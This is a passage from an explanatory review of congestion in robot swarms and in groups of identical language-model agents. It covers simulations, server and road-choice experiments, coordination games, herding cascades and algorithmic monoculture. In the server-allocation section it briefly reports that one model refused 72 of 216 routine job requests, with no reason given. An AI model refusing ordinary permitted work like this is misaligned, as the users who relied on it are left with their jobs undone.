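| 3 | 92 | 99 | 102 |
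| 4 | 57 | 73 | 115 |
| 5 | 21 | 79 | 114 |
| 6 | 22 | 43 | 105 |
| 8 | 2 | 35 | 110 |

Agents in the last column left traces on a virtual map. The traces faded over time and showed other agents where there had been recent activity and how crowded the tunnel was. The larger teams trained one agent at a time, and some agents learned to stay idle. The working agents formed two streams, one going in and one coming out.

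With eight agents, MAPPO scored 2 while another method reached 110, so MAPPO's low score reflects a failure to learn. But even the other method did no better with more than four agents.

The traces also need infrastructure that real robots might not have. The paper suggests synchronized servers or markings projected on the floor, and assumes the robots would read them accurately.

### When the best place attracts everyone

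A jam can also form because the robots' rule works as intended. In *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms*, Soma, Vardharajan and colleagues (2023) simulated up to 150 robots in an arena 4 metres square. The robots had to agree on which of two zones had more white tiles.

One strategy imitated how honey bees choose a nest. Each robot sampled a zone, returned to a central area and broadcast what it had found, broadcasting for longer if the zone was good. This drew more robots to the better zone, where robots trying to enter met robots trying to leave and formed a barrier at its edge. With 150 robots and a radio range of 0.4 or 0.8 metres, no run reached agreement within 6,000 seconds. With 120 robots, every run failed at the shorter range and some failed at the longer one. A few runs with only two robots also failed.

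In the second strategy, the robots moved in much the same way but passed a shared record from neighbour to neighbour. The barrier still formed, but information could get through it without any robot crossing, and every run reached the right answer. The third strategy removed most of the traffic by giving the robots permanent roles. A third of them stayed in each zone to take samples, and the rest stayed in the middle to relay messages. This strategy was the fastest, and its robots spent the least time avoiding collisions.

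Across the three strategies, the best number of robots was roughly 20 to 60. Permanent roles had another drawback, because robots that moved freely updated the shared record more often, so more updates conflicted. Above 60 robots, a longer radio range also increased conflicts.

The largest simulation of this kind had 16,384 robots. In *Swarm Engineering Through Quantitative Measurement of Swarm Robotic Principles*, Harwell and Gini (2019) compared three methods on a task where robots carried objects from one end of a rectangular arena to a nest at the other.

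- In the simplest, a robot wandered at random until it came across an object.
- In another, it remembered objects it had seen, with older memories fading, and went for the one it rated best.
- The most elaborate method added a halfway store, so that one robot could bring an object there and another could take it on to the nest.

The two methods that used memory did better in small swarms. In large ones they broke down, and random wandering gathered the most objects. Harwell and Gini attribute the breakdown to interference between robots. A likely reason is that robots that all look for the best object tend to head for the same few, whereas wandering robots spread out. (They didn't test this explanation separately.)

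Random wandering still used robots less efficiently. The method with memory and no halfway store gathered almost as much with 2,048 robots as random wandering did with 8,192, so an owner who could choose the number of robots would need only a quarter as many. Random wandering is the better choice for someone who already has 8,000 robots and wants to use them all. It also adapts better to changing conditions, which is why Harwell and Gini preferred it.

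### Does a larger floor solve the problem?

Swarm engineers can reasonably reply that a swarm is supposed to scale at constant density, and most of these experiments packed more robots into the same space. The experiments show that crowding is harmful, which nobody disputes, but they don't show that large numbers are harmful in themselves.

The ring experiment supports this reply. Alonso-Llanes and colleagues simulated a track about thirty times as long as their physical ring. Total congestion set in at about 750 robots, the same density as 25 on the original ring. Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues likewise report that enlarging the floor did not affect their results. The collision-avoiding agents in *GCBF+* also coped far better with growing numbers when their area grew too.

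Constant density is enough when robots affect only those nearby and everything they use grows with the swarm, as in the earlier example where each agent harmed only its two nearest neighbours. Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues state this condition for foraging robots, whose output grows linearly if the environment and the supply of objects grow in proportion to the number of robots.

Many tasks also require the robots to meet somewhere. Suppose ten robots fetch items from all over a floor and bring them to one place. Each round trip takes one minute, so they deliver ten items a minute. If the floor's area and the number of robots both grow a hundredfold, density is unchanged, but the floor is ten times as long and ten times as wide, so a round trip takes ten minutes. The thousand robots deliver 100 items a minute instead of 1,000, even if they never get in each other's way.

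If they all have to use one door that passes 60 robots a minute, the door becomes the limit at 360 robots. After that, a queue builds up outside. The average density of the floor is still the same, but the density at the door is not, and that is where the jam forms. Widening the home area in proportion to the floor would keep pace with deliveries, and building a separate home for every ten robots would restore the original rate for each group. Harwell and Gini enlarged their arena as the swarm grew but kept a single source of objects at one end and the nest at the other. (Density wasn't constant either. At the largest sizes tested, it rose from 2 robots per square metre in the smaller arenas to 3.6 in the largest.)

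The number of chargers limits how many robots can work at once. Suppose each robot works for 50 minutes and then charges for ten. Ten chargers can support a fleet of 60, with 50 robots working at any moment. If the fleet grows to 600 on a floor ten times the size but still has ten chargers, there are still only 50 robots working, while 540 wait to charge. If the waiting robots block the way to the chargers, the number working may fall below 50.

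A radio channel has a limited capacity. If it carries 1,000 messages a second and each robot sends ten a second, a hundred robots within range of each other fill it. With a short range, distant robots can use the same channel without interfering with each other, and the number within range stays constant as the swarm and the floor grow together. But if the whole swarm has to agree on something, information must cross the entire floor. A longer range reduces the number of relays needed but makes more robots share the same channel.

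EMHS hoped to run about 100,000 robots in its warehouses, and Kuckling and colleagues see dividing the rail grid into independent segments as a promising way to reach such numbers. This creates many small swarms, as scaling at constant density is meant to do. The segments stay independent only if each has its own packing station. If all orders have to pass through a single station, robots from different segments will meet there, however much rail there is elsewhere.

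## Why do copies of one model crowd onto the same option?

Copies of one language model that receive the same text may not differ in any way, unlike robots jammed at a doorway, which at least stand in different places. Each copy is a separate running process, but they all use the same weights, so the same input gives every copy the same probability of each possible response. An objective such as "finish your job" can't direct different copies to different servers, because every copy receives the same words.

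*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives a small example. Two identical robots start midway between two charging bays, and they can both recharge only if they go to different bays. Under any shared program without randomness, they both go left or both go right. If the program's reasoning leads one robot to leave the left bay to its partner, it leads the partner to do the same.

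### The limits of chance

Randomness helps, up to a point. If each robot goes left with probability p, they end up at different bays with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than a half. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the general version. When N copies choose independently from the same probabilities over K targets, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

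(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

This limit holds for every model, every shared prompt and every temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's output is). The limit falls quickly when there are as many targets as copies.

| Copies and targets | Best chance that every copy picks a different target |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.04% |

Dividing the targets perfectly, with one copy on each, is a strict test, and partial success usually has some value. Ten copies that choose at random among ten targets cover 6.5 of them on average, and as the numbers of copies and targets grow together, the share covered settles at about 63%. If the task is to agree instead, copies can succeed every time by always picking the same target.

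To do better, the copies need something that differs between them, and they have to use it. Yuan and colleagues gave two copies of a Qwen3.5 model ten steps to collect eight targets. The copies chose at the same moment and couldn't exchange messages. In one version of the task, a target counted only if exactly one copy chose it. At temperature zero, the copies never finished this version, even when one was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". After each collision, both changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

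Asking each copy to predict its partner's choice was more useful, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the copies had to choose different targets. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when both had to choose the same target, though the copies already did well at that without predictions.

*Theory of Scene* addresses this with written instructions. Each copy decides whether the task calls for dividing the targets or sharing them, works out a division for the whole team, and takes the part that matches its own label. Success on the dividing task was 41% with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 99% with these instructions. The copies already had the labels, but they had no common way of using them to divide the work. The main tests used only two copies.

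### How far the load can swing

Suppose N copies each choose server A with probability p, and X is the number that do. The average of X is Np. Its variance depends on r, the correlation between any two copies' choices:

variance of X = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r).

The formula adds p(1 − p) for each of the N copies and rp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of copies. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the same result for copies voting on an answer.

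With p = 0.5, a typical swing (one standard deviation) looks like this:

| N | Average load on A | Typical swing, r = 0 | Typical swing, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.6 (32% of the average) | 2.2 (44%) |
| 100 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 17 (33%) |
| 1,000 | 500 | 16 (3%) | 159 (32%) |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 1,582 (32%) |

When choices are independent, one copy's unusual choice tends to cancel another's, so the load becomes steadier relative to its average as copies are added. An operator with 1,000 independent copies could leave 10% spare capacity on each server and almost never need more. With a correlation of only 0.1 between the copies' choices, a swing of 159 copies is routine. Adding copies doesn't average this out, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of copies, and the pairs soon account for nearly all of the variance. *Why Better Models Can Create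 Riskier Systems* (2026), a paper on language-model traders, calls the variation that remains a "floor". At a correlation of 0.1, the load from 1,000 copies, or from a million, varies about as much relative to its average as the load from ten independent copies.

With ten copies the two columns are hard to tell apart (1.6 against 2.2), so a small trial would give little warning.

A shared input that changes from one occasion to the next is enough to correlate copies' choices, even if the copies never communicate. Suppose a status page has one wording on half of all days and another wording on the rest. Each copy picks A with probability 0.34 under the first wording and 0.66 under the second, and on any given day the copies choose independently. Over many days, the probability p averages 0.5 and the correlation r between two copies' choices is about 0.1. With 1,000 copies, the load on A is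 usually near 340 or near 660.

The variance captures only one kind of crowding. If every copy always picks A, p is 1 and the variance is zero, but A gets the whole load. Designers therefore have to check both the average load on each option and how much that load varies.

### Nine agents and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured how much this crowding reduces completed work. Sixteen language-model agents each had one job to finish before a deadline. In every round, an agent could send its job to server A, send it to server B or wait. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. When a server received more requests than it could process, it rejected the excess at random. Server A was out of order at first and recovered in the third of four rounds, but the status report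 was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable.

In the central test, the researchers scripted the first three rounds, leaving nine agents with one decision each. They then showed all nine a record of a job that had just succeeded at A. They gave the agents identical prompts and told each one to complete its own job.

| Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
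| 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 0 | 9 | 2 |

If a coordinator assigned the jobs, eight would get done. If the agents instead chose independently, each with the same probability of choosing A, they would complete at most 7.40 on average, by choosing A about 74% of the time. If every agent chooses A, six jobs get done and B goes unused.

Selfishness explains little of this loss. When the other eight agents all go to A, the ninth has a 67% chance of getting its job done there but would be certain of a place at B. Everyone choosing A is therefore not an equilibrium, unlike the crowded short road in the earlier traffic example. Selfish agents who knew the capacities and how many agents remained could settle on choosing A with probability 0.81, completing 7.29 jobs on average. That is 0.11 jobs fewer than with the best independent choice, compared with 1.40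 fewer when every agent chooses A.

Ezaki and colleagues ran 24 groups of nine agents for each of five models. The table gives the average number of jobs completed in the final round. For the last column, each agent also saw a private random number between 0 and 1, with no explanation of its purpose.

| Model | No success record | Success record | Success record and private number |
|---|---|---|---|
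| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | about 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | about 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

With the record alone, the first four models sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to A. Gemini made the opposite mistake, sending 147 of 216 requests to the smaller server. The record was true and useful, since without it Sol's agents mostly ignored a working server. Still, no model reached 7.40 in either condition, so the record changed where the agents crowded but did not cause the crowding.

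To test whether the agents chose A because they didn't know how many competitors they had, the researchers told Luna and Haiku that nine agents were active. Haiku still chose A in every decision. Luna chose A more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another, with no overall change.

The crowding also doesn't require any hidden link between the agents. Ezaki and colleagues estimated each model's response probabilities from eleven groups and used them to predict how many jobs a twelfth group would complete if its members chose independently. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the predicted averages were off by a mean of 0.056 jobs.

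An earlier stage of the experiment shows that responding more reliably to good information can make a group do worse. At that stage, twelve agents remained, and A had just recovered but nobody had tried it yet. Without a description of how A might recover, Luna and Haiku never tried it in 1,152 decisions. With the description and a more detailed status report, Haiku chose A 99% of the time and Luna 58%. Although Haiku's agents responded more reliably as individuals, its groups completed 6.1 of eight possible jobs, compared with 7.5 for Luna's.

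Luna agents crowded onto the same server even when both servers worked throughout. In this version, agents could see the previous round's traffic, and all sixteen first chose server A. The ten that A rejected then all moved to B, and the eight that B rejected went back to A. The agents took four rounds to finish work that a good split would have finished in two. When the researchers hid the traffic figures, the average wait fell from 1.25 rounds to 0.83.

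### Private random numbers

The unexplained number helped Sol and Gemini a great deal and Luna and Haiku hardly at all. Sol apparently applied a threshold to the number. In a separate test, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, and chose B in 44 of 66 cases when the number was 0.7 or higher. Opus refused 72 of its 216 requests when the number was present. The simulation counted these refusals as waiting, so Opus's 5.71 is a poor measure of how it would have divided the work.

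Any number in the prompt might change a model's behaviour. To check, the researchers drew 24 numbers and used each nine times. In one condition all nine members of a group saw the same number, and in the other they saw nine different ones. Both conditions used the same 216 prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
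|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol chose A 160 times out of 216 with common numbers and 158 times with different ones, so p was practically unchanged. But with common numbers, 17 groups sent everything to A and the other seven sent nearly everything to B, a correlation of more than 0.8 between members of the same group. By the variance formula, the number of requests to A typically varied by about 3.6, compared with 1.3 for independent choices. Sol did worse with a common number than with no number. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) explains in general mathematical terms that shared randomness cannot separate identical programs, because they all see the same value.

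If a model ignores the number, a designer can add a rule for using it. Under one rule, agents with numbers below 0.22 had to use B and the rest were free to choose. Haiku's completions rose from 6.00 to 7.33, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the agents that were free to choose also chose B. A stricter rule also required everyone else to use A. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and averaged 7.46, but Luna did no better than with the looser rule.

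Even if every agent follows the strict rule perfectly, the group completes fewer than eight jobs on average, because the number of agents that draw a low number varies from group to group. This shortfall shrinks as the system grows. Suppose we scale the example up a hundredfold, to 900 agents and servers with capacities of 600 and 200. If each agent independently chooses A with probability 0.72, A receives about 648 requests, give or take 13, so both servers are almost always full and the group completes 800 jobs. If all 900 agents choose A, the group still completes only 600.

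So private randomness becomes more effective with more copies, provided that the odds suit the capacities. Nobody has shown that models choose suitable odds without help. Ezaki and colleagues did not test whether Sol or Gemini would use their numbers differently if the ratio between the servers' capacities changed. The paper proposes, but does not test, an alternative in which a coordinator sees all the pending jobs and assigns each one in turn.

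### When crowding costs nothing

Unanimous choices are harmless if the chosen server can handle everyone. With n jobs waiting, h rounds left and capacities a and b, the number of jobs lost when everyone keeps choosing A is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha).

The first term is the number of jobs both servers together could finish in time, and the second is the number A could finish alone. With nine jobs, one round and capacities of 6 and 2, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2.

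| Situation | Predicted loss | Haiku | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine jobs, one round, capacities 6 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.96 |
| Capacity of A cut to 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Six jobs instead of nine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rounds instead of one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luna beat the prediction in the second row because some of its agents chose B. In that setting, the success record reduced the number of jobs Luna completed from 4.71 to 3.75.

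None of these models would have shown a fault in a trial with up to six agents. The loss appears with the seventh agent, reaches two jobs with the eighth, and stays at two however many more join, because the best plan for eight agents already fills both servers. If capacity grows with the number of agents, the loss grows too, and it is 200 jobs in the example with 900 agents.

### One-shot games between copies

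Simple games can separate copies' tendency to give the same answer from their ability to avoid it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things like a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others were rewarded for matching an unseen partner's answer or for giving a different one. Models were paired with copies of themselves, and people with other people.

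| Task | Copies that matched | People who matched |
|---|---|---|
| Name anything valid | 58% | 14% |
| Match your partner | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from your partner | 27% | 4% |

The models understood the task. When copies had to give different answers, their written reasoning was mostly about picking something obscure, but two copies often picked the same obscure answer. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time, and even the best model, DeepSeek-R1, did so 11% of the time.

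The average number of matches grows with the number of pairs, so a 27% chance of matching that may seem tolerable for two copies produces many matches among hundreds. Three copies make three pairs and average 0.8 matches, while 300 copies make 44,850 pairs and average about 12,000.

Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to reduce matching. Raising the temperature as far as each model allowed helped, but people still did better. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered matching by only 2 percentage points. The most effective change was to have each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, which cut matching to 12%. The models therefore had enough possible answers to spread out more than they did, though they were still poor at picking at random.

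In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models payoff tables and told each one that the other players were running the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 meaning the players did as well as an equilibrium without communication. Most models did well when both players gained by choosing the same option, but several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 when the players gained by choosing different ones.

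Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored well even on the games that required different choices. With two options, copies given identical prompts would differ at most half the time, so they could not have scored this well. In the study, the copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, and the stronger models may have used those positions to tell themselves apart.

Sinishaw and colleagues also tested games with four to six copies split into two teams. Two of the eleven models in these games, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B, scored about 0.5 on a congestion game with two options but slightly below zero with three. The team games excluded the strongest models because of cost, so the results don't show how those models would have done with more than two copies.

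### Escaping a tie

Copies can stay crowded on the same option even when they see that their choice was bad and get to choose again. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) arranged 3, 5 or 11 copies in a ring, where each picked one of two colours and tried to differ from its two neighbours. Because the ring had an odd number of places, at least one pair of neighbours had to clash. If all the copies start with the same colour, each sees a clash and has good reason to switch, so they all switch together and the clash continues.

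GPT-4.1 Nano hardly ever got out of this loop. It scored between 1 and 4 on a scale where 100 means the best possible colouring throughout. OpenAI's o3 scored between 58 and 73. Its notes between rounds show that it escaped by first choosing whatever colour its neighbours weren't using and later deciding to wait a turn before switching. In a few extra trials with three copies, GPT-5.1 used the rule that the copy with the lowest-numbered label switches and the others stay.

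A simple program did better than o3. It let each place in the ring reconsider its colour with 30% probability each round, and scored between 75 and 83. Engineers use random delays in much the same way to keep machines from retrying all at once.

Language models rarely produce this kind of randomness by themselves. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) asked four recent models to choose at random between two equally good options. Some always gave the same answer, and others chose based on the options' labels. One model correctly calculated the probability it was supposed to follow, but wrote that it took the likelier outcome because it had no random number generator.

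Wang then offered the models a die whose weights they could set. Each agent had to pick one of three roles and avoid sharing a role with its six neighbours. Sometimes an agent shared its role with one neighbour but would have shared any other role with more. Claude Opus 5.5 used the die to switch roles anyway in 21 of 96 such cases. Its reason was that the neighbour with the same role faced the same situation, so if both stayed, the conflict would remain. The other three models almost never did this, and without the die no model switched.

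On a grid of 81 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 removed every conflict within 22 rounds from one starting position and 34 from another. The other models still had between 17 and 22 conflicts after 40 rounds. Neighbours on the grid never moved at the same time, though, so the die did more to free stuck agents than to break ties between simultaneous moves.

In a second task, agents travelled in opposite directions along three lanes. GPT-6.2 Astra gave nearly the same answer every time it faced the same blockage, and the die more than halved the number of stuck agents. But extra randomness hurts when the copies already differ enough. Claude Opus 5.5 varied its answers without the die, which only made its traffic take longer to settle into one-way lanes.

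### Where identical behaviour helps

Copies are very good at agreeing on a convention, such as a file format, a meeting point or which side to pass on. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, the share of model answers that were the number 1 rose from 5.8% when the models could name any positive number to 79% when they had to match a partner. Yuan and colleagues found that copies with ordinary prompting succeeded in 97% of trials when both had to choose the same target. Asking them to predict each other first reduced this to 87%, because each copy chose in its own way when the options were nearly equal.

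Raising the temperature makes copies less likely to collide but also less likely to agree, so it can help with one task and hurt with another. If a team has to meet in one place and then search separate rooms, its copies need to behave identically when meeting and differently when searching, and no single setting provides both.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field holds the same variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

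In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm can draw up its own list with a human evaluator, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet at that level both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it, just as drivers in Braess's paradox would be better off without the new road.

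The loss falls on the firm that chooses second, because it has to take the second name on a shared list. If it used its own list, it would often get an independent opinion about who is best, and two independent opinions can be worth more than one that is slightly more accurate. If the algorithm is accurate enough, this advantage disappears and both firms should use the algorithm.

In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms each have room for a quarter of the applicants. If one firm's AI agent studies CVs and the other's studies reference letters, 73% of the people they hire are highly productive. If both agents study the same documents, 69% are.

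That loss is much smaller than the quarter of capacity that went unused in the server experiment. A firm that loses its first choice can still hire the next candidate, but a job that a full server rejects in the last round never gets done. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there.

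*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a monoculture can be as accurate as a variety of algorithms, or more so. In its simulations, a single shared system that combined many algorithms produced the best hiring. Separate algorithms were close behind, and one ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Accuracy therefore depends more on the number of independent assessments than on whether everyone uses the same system. But the agents choosing between servers already had correct information about A and had no way to decide which of them should go to B, so better assessments would not have filled the second server.

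## Do feedback, better models or mixed models reduce the crowding?

If copies of a model keep choosing the same option, their operator could show them how their earlier choices turned out, switch to a more capable model, or run a mix of models. Researchers have tested all three, mostly in 2026 and mostly with 50 agents or fewer. Each reduced crowding in some experiments and increased it in others.

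### Four traffic messages

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave language-model commuters a choice between two identical roads. A road carrying n of the N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so everyone needs 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road. If a fraction p takes one road, the average travel time is 60 + 160 × (p − ½)² minutes.

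Researchers simulated 60 days of commuting using fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned off. Every morning, they gave each copy the roads it had taken and its travel times over the past five days, plus one of four traffic messages. They told all the copies to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. They ran each version ten times.

| Message | What the agents did | Average minutes |
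|---|---|---|
| None | Almost all changed roads every day | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | Swung back and forth less widely | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | Stayed close to an even split | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers would follow it | About 96% stayed on one road | 95 |

Agents flipping coins would have averaged 60.8 minutes, better than with any of the messages.

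Even without a message, feedback from their own trips kept the agents moving together. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the other. All 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, so the next day's split was 48 to 2. The crowd then moved back and forth between the roads.

After the warning, agents stopped switching roads but stayed crowded on one of them. They avoided the emptier road because they expected others to rush to it. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the busy road took 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would have needed only 26.4, so this was not an equilibrium. Experience didn't correct the mistake either. When the researchers extended the ten runs to day 100, none of them escaped the crowding. In matching runs with 20 agents, the few that tried the emptier road had a fast trip but nearly always went back to the busy one the next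 day.

Giving the agents more information had mixed effects. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning cut the average from 95 to 86 minutes, but adding them to the plain tip raised it from 64 to 80. When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times on day 31, at least 96% of the agents took the empty road that morning and jammed it. The swings then shrank, and the average fell to between 67 and 74 minutes.

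Warning only some of the agents worked well. With 20 agents, the average was 71 minutes when all of them saw travel times, 95 when all of them got the warning, and 65 when five got the warning and the rest saw travel times. About 70% of agents that saw travel times chose the previously emptier road, compared with 4% of those that got the warning. If a fraction x gets the warning and nobody's habits change, the split is even when

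0.70 × (1 − x) + 0.04 × x = 0.5,

which gives x = 0.30. An operator would have to measure both percentages for its own model, and would need a different x if one road could carry more traffic than the other.

### People in the same game

The researchers also had 240 people play in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds. The people averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw travel times and 61.8 minutes with the tip and warning. Both averages are about what coin flips would give. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes in the same two conditions.

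Some people usually took the road named in the tip, others usually avoided it, and most kept that habit throughout the session. Under the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days. The variety among people probably helped balance traffic between the roads, although the experiment didn't isolate its effect. The comparison also isn't exact, because the researchers asked only the agents to think about how others might react.

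### Seeing what other agents do

Feedback can also include other agents' individual choices. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small Qwen model play six games for 20 rounds each. At first, each agent knew only its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added between 0 and 90 one-way links, each letting one agent see another's past choices.

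In games where copying a popular choice helped the group, more links between agents raised the score or made little difference. In a version of the bar problem, more links tended to lower the score. They also lowered it when agents could contribute to a common fund or keep their money, because the agents copied one another's low contributions. With the number of links fixed at 40, the worst arrangement for these games was two tightly linked clusters joined by a single bridge, which scored 13% to 33% lower than the best arrangement. These trends were uneven, and they come from one small model and only one congestion game.

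Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, also found that agents were steadier when they had less information about others. Agents that repeatedly chose routes in a network of the kind Braess described switched less and came closer to equilibrium when they didn't see others' choices. Summarizing past rounds instead of supplying a full transcript also helped, as did telling agents how much better the best route would have been instead of only their own payoff. But reaching equilibrium doesn't necessarily reduce congestion, as Braess's paradox shows.

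Even the format of a status report can determine whether copies move together. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle. At each of 100 steps, an agent read a description of the others' positions relative to its own, then moved forward, moved back or stayed put. The researchers described the positions with either six summary numbers or a 24-bar histogram, which they labelled in two ways.

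With the summary numbers, GPT-5.4 mini's agents gathered at nearly the same point in all 12 runs in which moving forward brought an agent forward. They never did so with either histogram. By contrast, when each move covered a larger distance, Claude's agents gathered in all six runs with each histogram and in none with the summary numbers.

The summary left out some detail, so information and format both differed in that comparison. To separate the two effects, the researchers showed GPT, Claude and Gemini models the same frozen positions in both histogram styles. The models' choices changed even though only the labels differed. This suggests that rewording a status page, or switching the model that reads it, could make a fleet start acting in unison. The experiment doesn't show how well the agents would gather or spread out if asked, because nobody had told them to do either.

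### When each agent sees a running count

Agents can still crowd onto the same options when they act one after another instead of all at once. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using 13 models and 168,480 agents in total. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. The agents had different profiles and musical tastes.

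For every model, one group of 1,440 agents chose without knowing what others had recommended. In another eight groups of 720, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had so far. In a further eight, the songs also appeared in order of popularity. All the counts started at zero, so the first few agents' choices determined which songs led early on.

For all 13 models, in the groups with ordered lists, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's final popularity better than its appeal to agents choosing independently did. The researchers compared the results with an earlier experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. On a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, the models' recommendations differed from independent choices about four times as much as people's downloads did. Without the ordering, they differed about nine times as much.

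In 15 of 16 groups, people's choices moved back towards the independent ranking in the second half. The models' choices did not consistently move back, and with ordered lists their average change was close to zero. People had heard the songs rather than read the lyrics, so these ratios are only a rough guide. A popular song doesn't get worse as more agents recommend it, so the agents had no reason to avoid the crowd. The results are therefore more relevant to a fleet choosing suppliers or search results from a popularity list than to one sharing a road.

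### Do more capable models crowd less?

Better models did reduce the crowding in that experiment. Models that scored higher on a general intelligence index made choices that were closer to independent, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was ordered by popularity.

Results were less consistent in the road experiment. Under the warning, turning on reasoning cut GPT-5.4 mini's average from 91.5 minutes to 70.0 at low effort and 74.7 at medium effort. But the newer GPT-6 Luna did worse with reasoning. Without it, Luna averaged 67.8 minutes with the tip and 78.4 with the warning. At its default reasoning level, it averaged 92.4 and 89.5, and its agents stayed on one road in all ten runs. The plain tip alone made them avoid the emptier road, and their written reasons mostly mentioned other drivers switching or crowding.

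*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports that larger models overloaded a shared resource more often than smaller ones. Four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for two. Larger models exceeded its capacity in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, while coin flips would have exceeded it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson warn that part of the gap between larger and smaller models may come from other differences between the runs, in the personalities they assigned to agents and in how they added randomness. Personality alone can have a large effect. With three agents and room for one, teams of "optimists" exceeded capacity in 89% of rounds and cautious teams in 25%.

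Capable models may crowd partly because they all draw the same conclusion from the same facts. This is harmless if the conclusion suits everyone. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports that simulated market prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when the researchers gave all the models commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, prices in markets made up entirely of language models strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did with random traders alone.

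### When a stronger model stops being an advantage

A company might choose a stronger model to beat its competitors' agents, whatever the effect on total congestion. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) used the minority game, a simplified version of the bar problem, to work out when a stronger model stops giving an advantage. In this game, an odd number of agents simultaneously choose side A or B. Those on the less popular side gain a point, and the others lose one.

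Suppose recent results lead each weaker agent to pick one side, A, with probability ½ + ε, where ε is small. Each stronger agent notices this bias and picks B with probability q. With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, a population of 100 splits on average as follows (100 is even, but it keeps the arithmetic simple).

| Stronger agents | Choosing A | Choosing B | Stronger agents' score | Weaker agents' score |
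|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 44 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | Tie | Tie |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 90 | 24 | 76 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

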